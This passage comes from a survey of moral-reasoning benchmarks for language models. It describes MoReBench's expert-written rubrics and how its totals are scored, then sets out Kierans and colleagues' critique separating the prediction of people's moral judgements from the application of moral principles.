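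Some priorities don't show up in single cases. Suppose a hospital serves two districts, and a member of its ethics committee wants the burden of broken confidences to fall equally on both. The member can't say whether the system should reveal a particular patient's secret without knowing whose secrets it reveals elsewhere. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable, and show that comparisons of single cases can't even establish that the strongest ones exist. Keeping a profile for every act wouldn't capture the member's priority, because no individual act is unequal. The entry for that priority has to describe the whole policy, as the norm functions in *MoralityGym* do.

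### Marking the reasoning

The tests described so far in this section mainly measure what a person or a model decides. *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, scores how a language model reasons about moral problems on which people can defend different conclusions. In 59 per cent of its 1,000 scenarios the model advises somebody, for example about whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked, and in the rest it acts on its own. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, about 23 for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed each set.

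The criteria fall under five headings:

| Heading | What the criteria check | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | finds the relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6% |
| Logical process | explains how the considerations interact | 24.2% |
| Helpful outcome | clarifies the available options and their implications | 16.1% |
| Clear process | reasons clearly and systematically | 13.1% |
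| Harmless outcome | avoids illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% |

This is a rich profile, but the main result for each scenario is a single total. Every criterion has a weight from 1 to 3 if the reasoning should meet it, or from −1 to −3 if it should not. Reasoning that does everything right scores 100 and reasoning that does everything wrong scores 0. (The printed formula doesn't quite match this description. Taken literally, it raises the score for meeting a criterion with a negative weight, and it runs from −1 to 1.)

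Like any weighted share, the total can give the same score to very different failures. Judging from the published frequencies, the absolute values of the weights in an average scenario add up to about 52. Suppose one model recommends something dangerous and fails two criteria weighted 3 each. It loses 6 of the 52 points and scores 88. Another model gives safe advice but overlooks three considerations weighted 2 each, and it also scores 88. Most people would prefer advice from the second model. A reader could tell the two apart by their scores under the five headings.

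A second version of the total corrects for length, since a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion. It multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides by the average length of its reasoning in characters. A model that scores 60 with 2,000 characters drops to 30, and one that scores 40 with 1,000 characters stays at 40 and overtakes it. How much brevity should count depends on the user, since a nurse in an emergency needs it more than an ethics committee with time to deliberate.

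The rubrics don't appear to favour either conclusion when experts disagree. For 30 scenarios, one group of experts wrote good reasoning for one conclusion and another group wrote good reasoning for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of reasoning received average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, with no statistically significant difference. In the same comparison, the scores distinguished good reasoning from mediocre and poor reasoning.

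When Chiu and colleagues applied the rubrics to language models, neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it reasoned about moral problems. A smaller set of 150 examples tested whether models could reason within five moral theories. The models did better with some theories, notably Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. The researchers think this may be a side effect of common training methods. Another language model marked the answers, and its agreement with human experts was good but far from perfect (about 76, where 100 is complete agreement), so small differences between models are in doubt.

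### Predicting opinions and applying principles

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that moral competence involves two problems and that most tests of this kind measure performance on the wrong one. The moral value problem is to predict how a group's judgements on a question will be distributed. The moral norm problem is to apply a moral theory's principles to the relevant features of a case and reach a judgement with a valid justification.

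A system can be good at predicting people's moral judgments but bad at moral reasoning, or the reverse. It might correctly predict that 70 per cent of people would approve of the doctor's warning, yet be unable to explain why. Another system might validly derive from a strict theory of confidentiality that the doctor must stay silent, which contradicts the 70 per cent. Kierans and colleagues also report a study by José Luiz Nunes and colleagues, who gave language models one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete violations. The models' answers were consistent within each questionnaire but often contradictory between the two.

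By this definition, the ratings in *MM-SCALE* address only part of the value problem. A model can match the mean of the ratings 1, 4 and 4 without predicting that anyone gave a 1.

Kierans and colleagues count *MoReBench* among the tests that assess reasoning, but they object that its criteria are written for particular scenarios, not drawn from a shared account of how each theory works, and that when a model fails one, it is hard to tell whether it didn't understand the norm or misapplied it. They also think the scoring can reward a model for listing considerations that play no part in its conclusion. This is a fair criticism of the criteria under "identifying", the largest heading, but less fair to the whole rubric, since almost a quarter of the criteria concern how the considerations interact.

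Their most general complaint is that every test depends on the features its designers thought of. If the experts who write criteria for the doctor's case never consider that the partner may already know about the infection, a response that includes a question about this would get no credit, even though the answer could remove the main reason for the warning. Adding more headings to the profile wouldn't fix this, because designers can't add a heading for something nobody has thought of.

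Kierans and colleagues propose that researchers and moral philosophers build shared descriptions of the main theories, with expert examples of how to apply them, and that tests report the two kinds of competence separately. This would help with theories that have definite procedures. It would help only partly with a theory like Ross's. An examiner could check whether a model had identified the duties of confidentiality and of not harming others. But Ross left the weighing of duties to individual judgement, so the examiner would have no derivation to mark when the two conflict.
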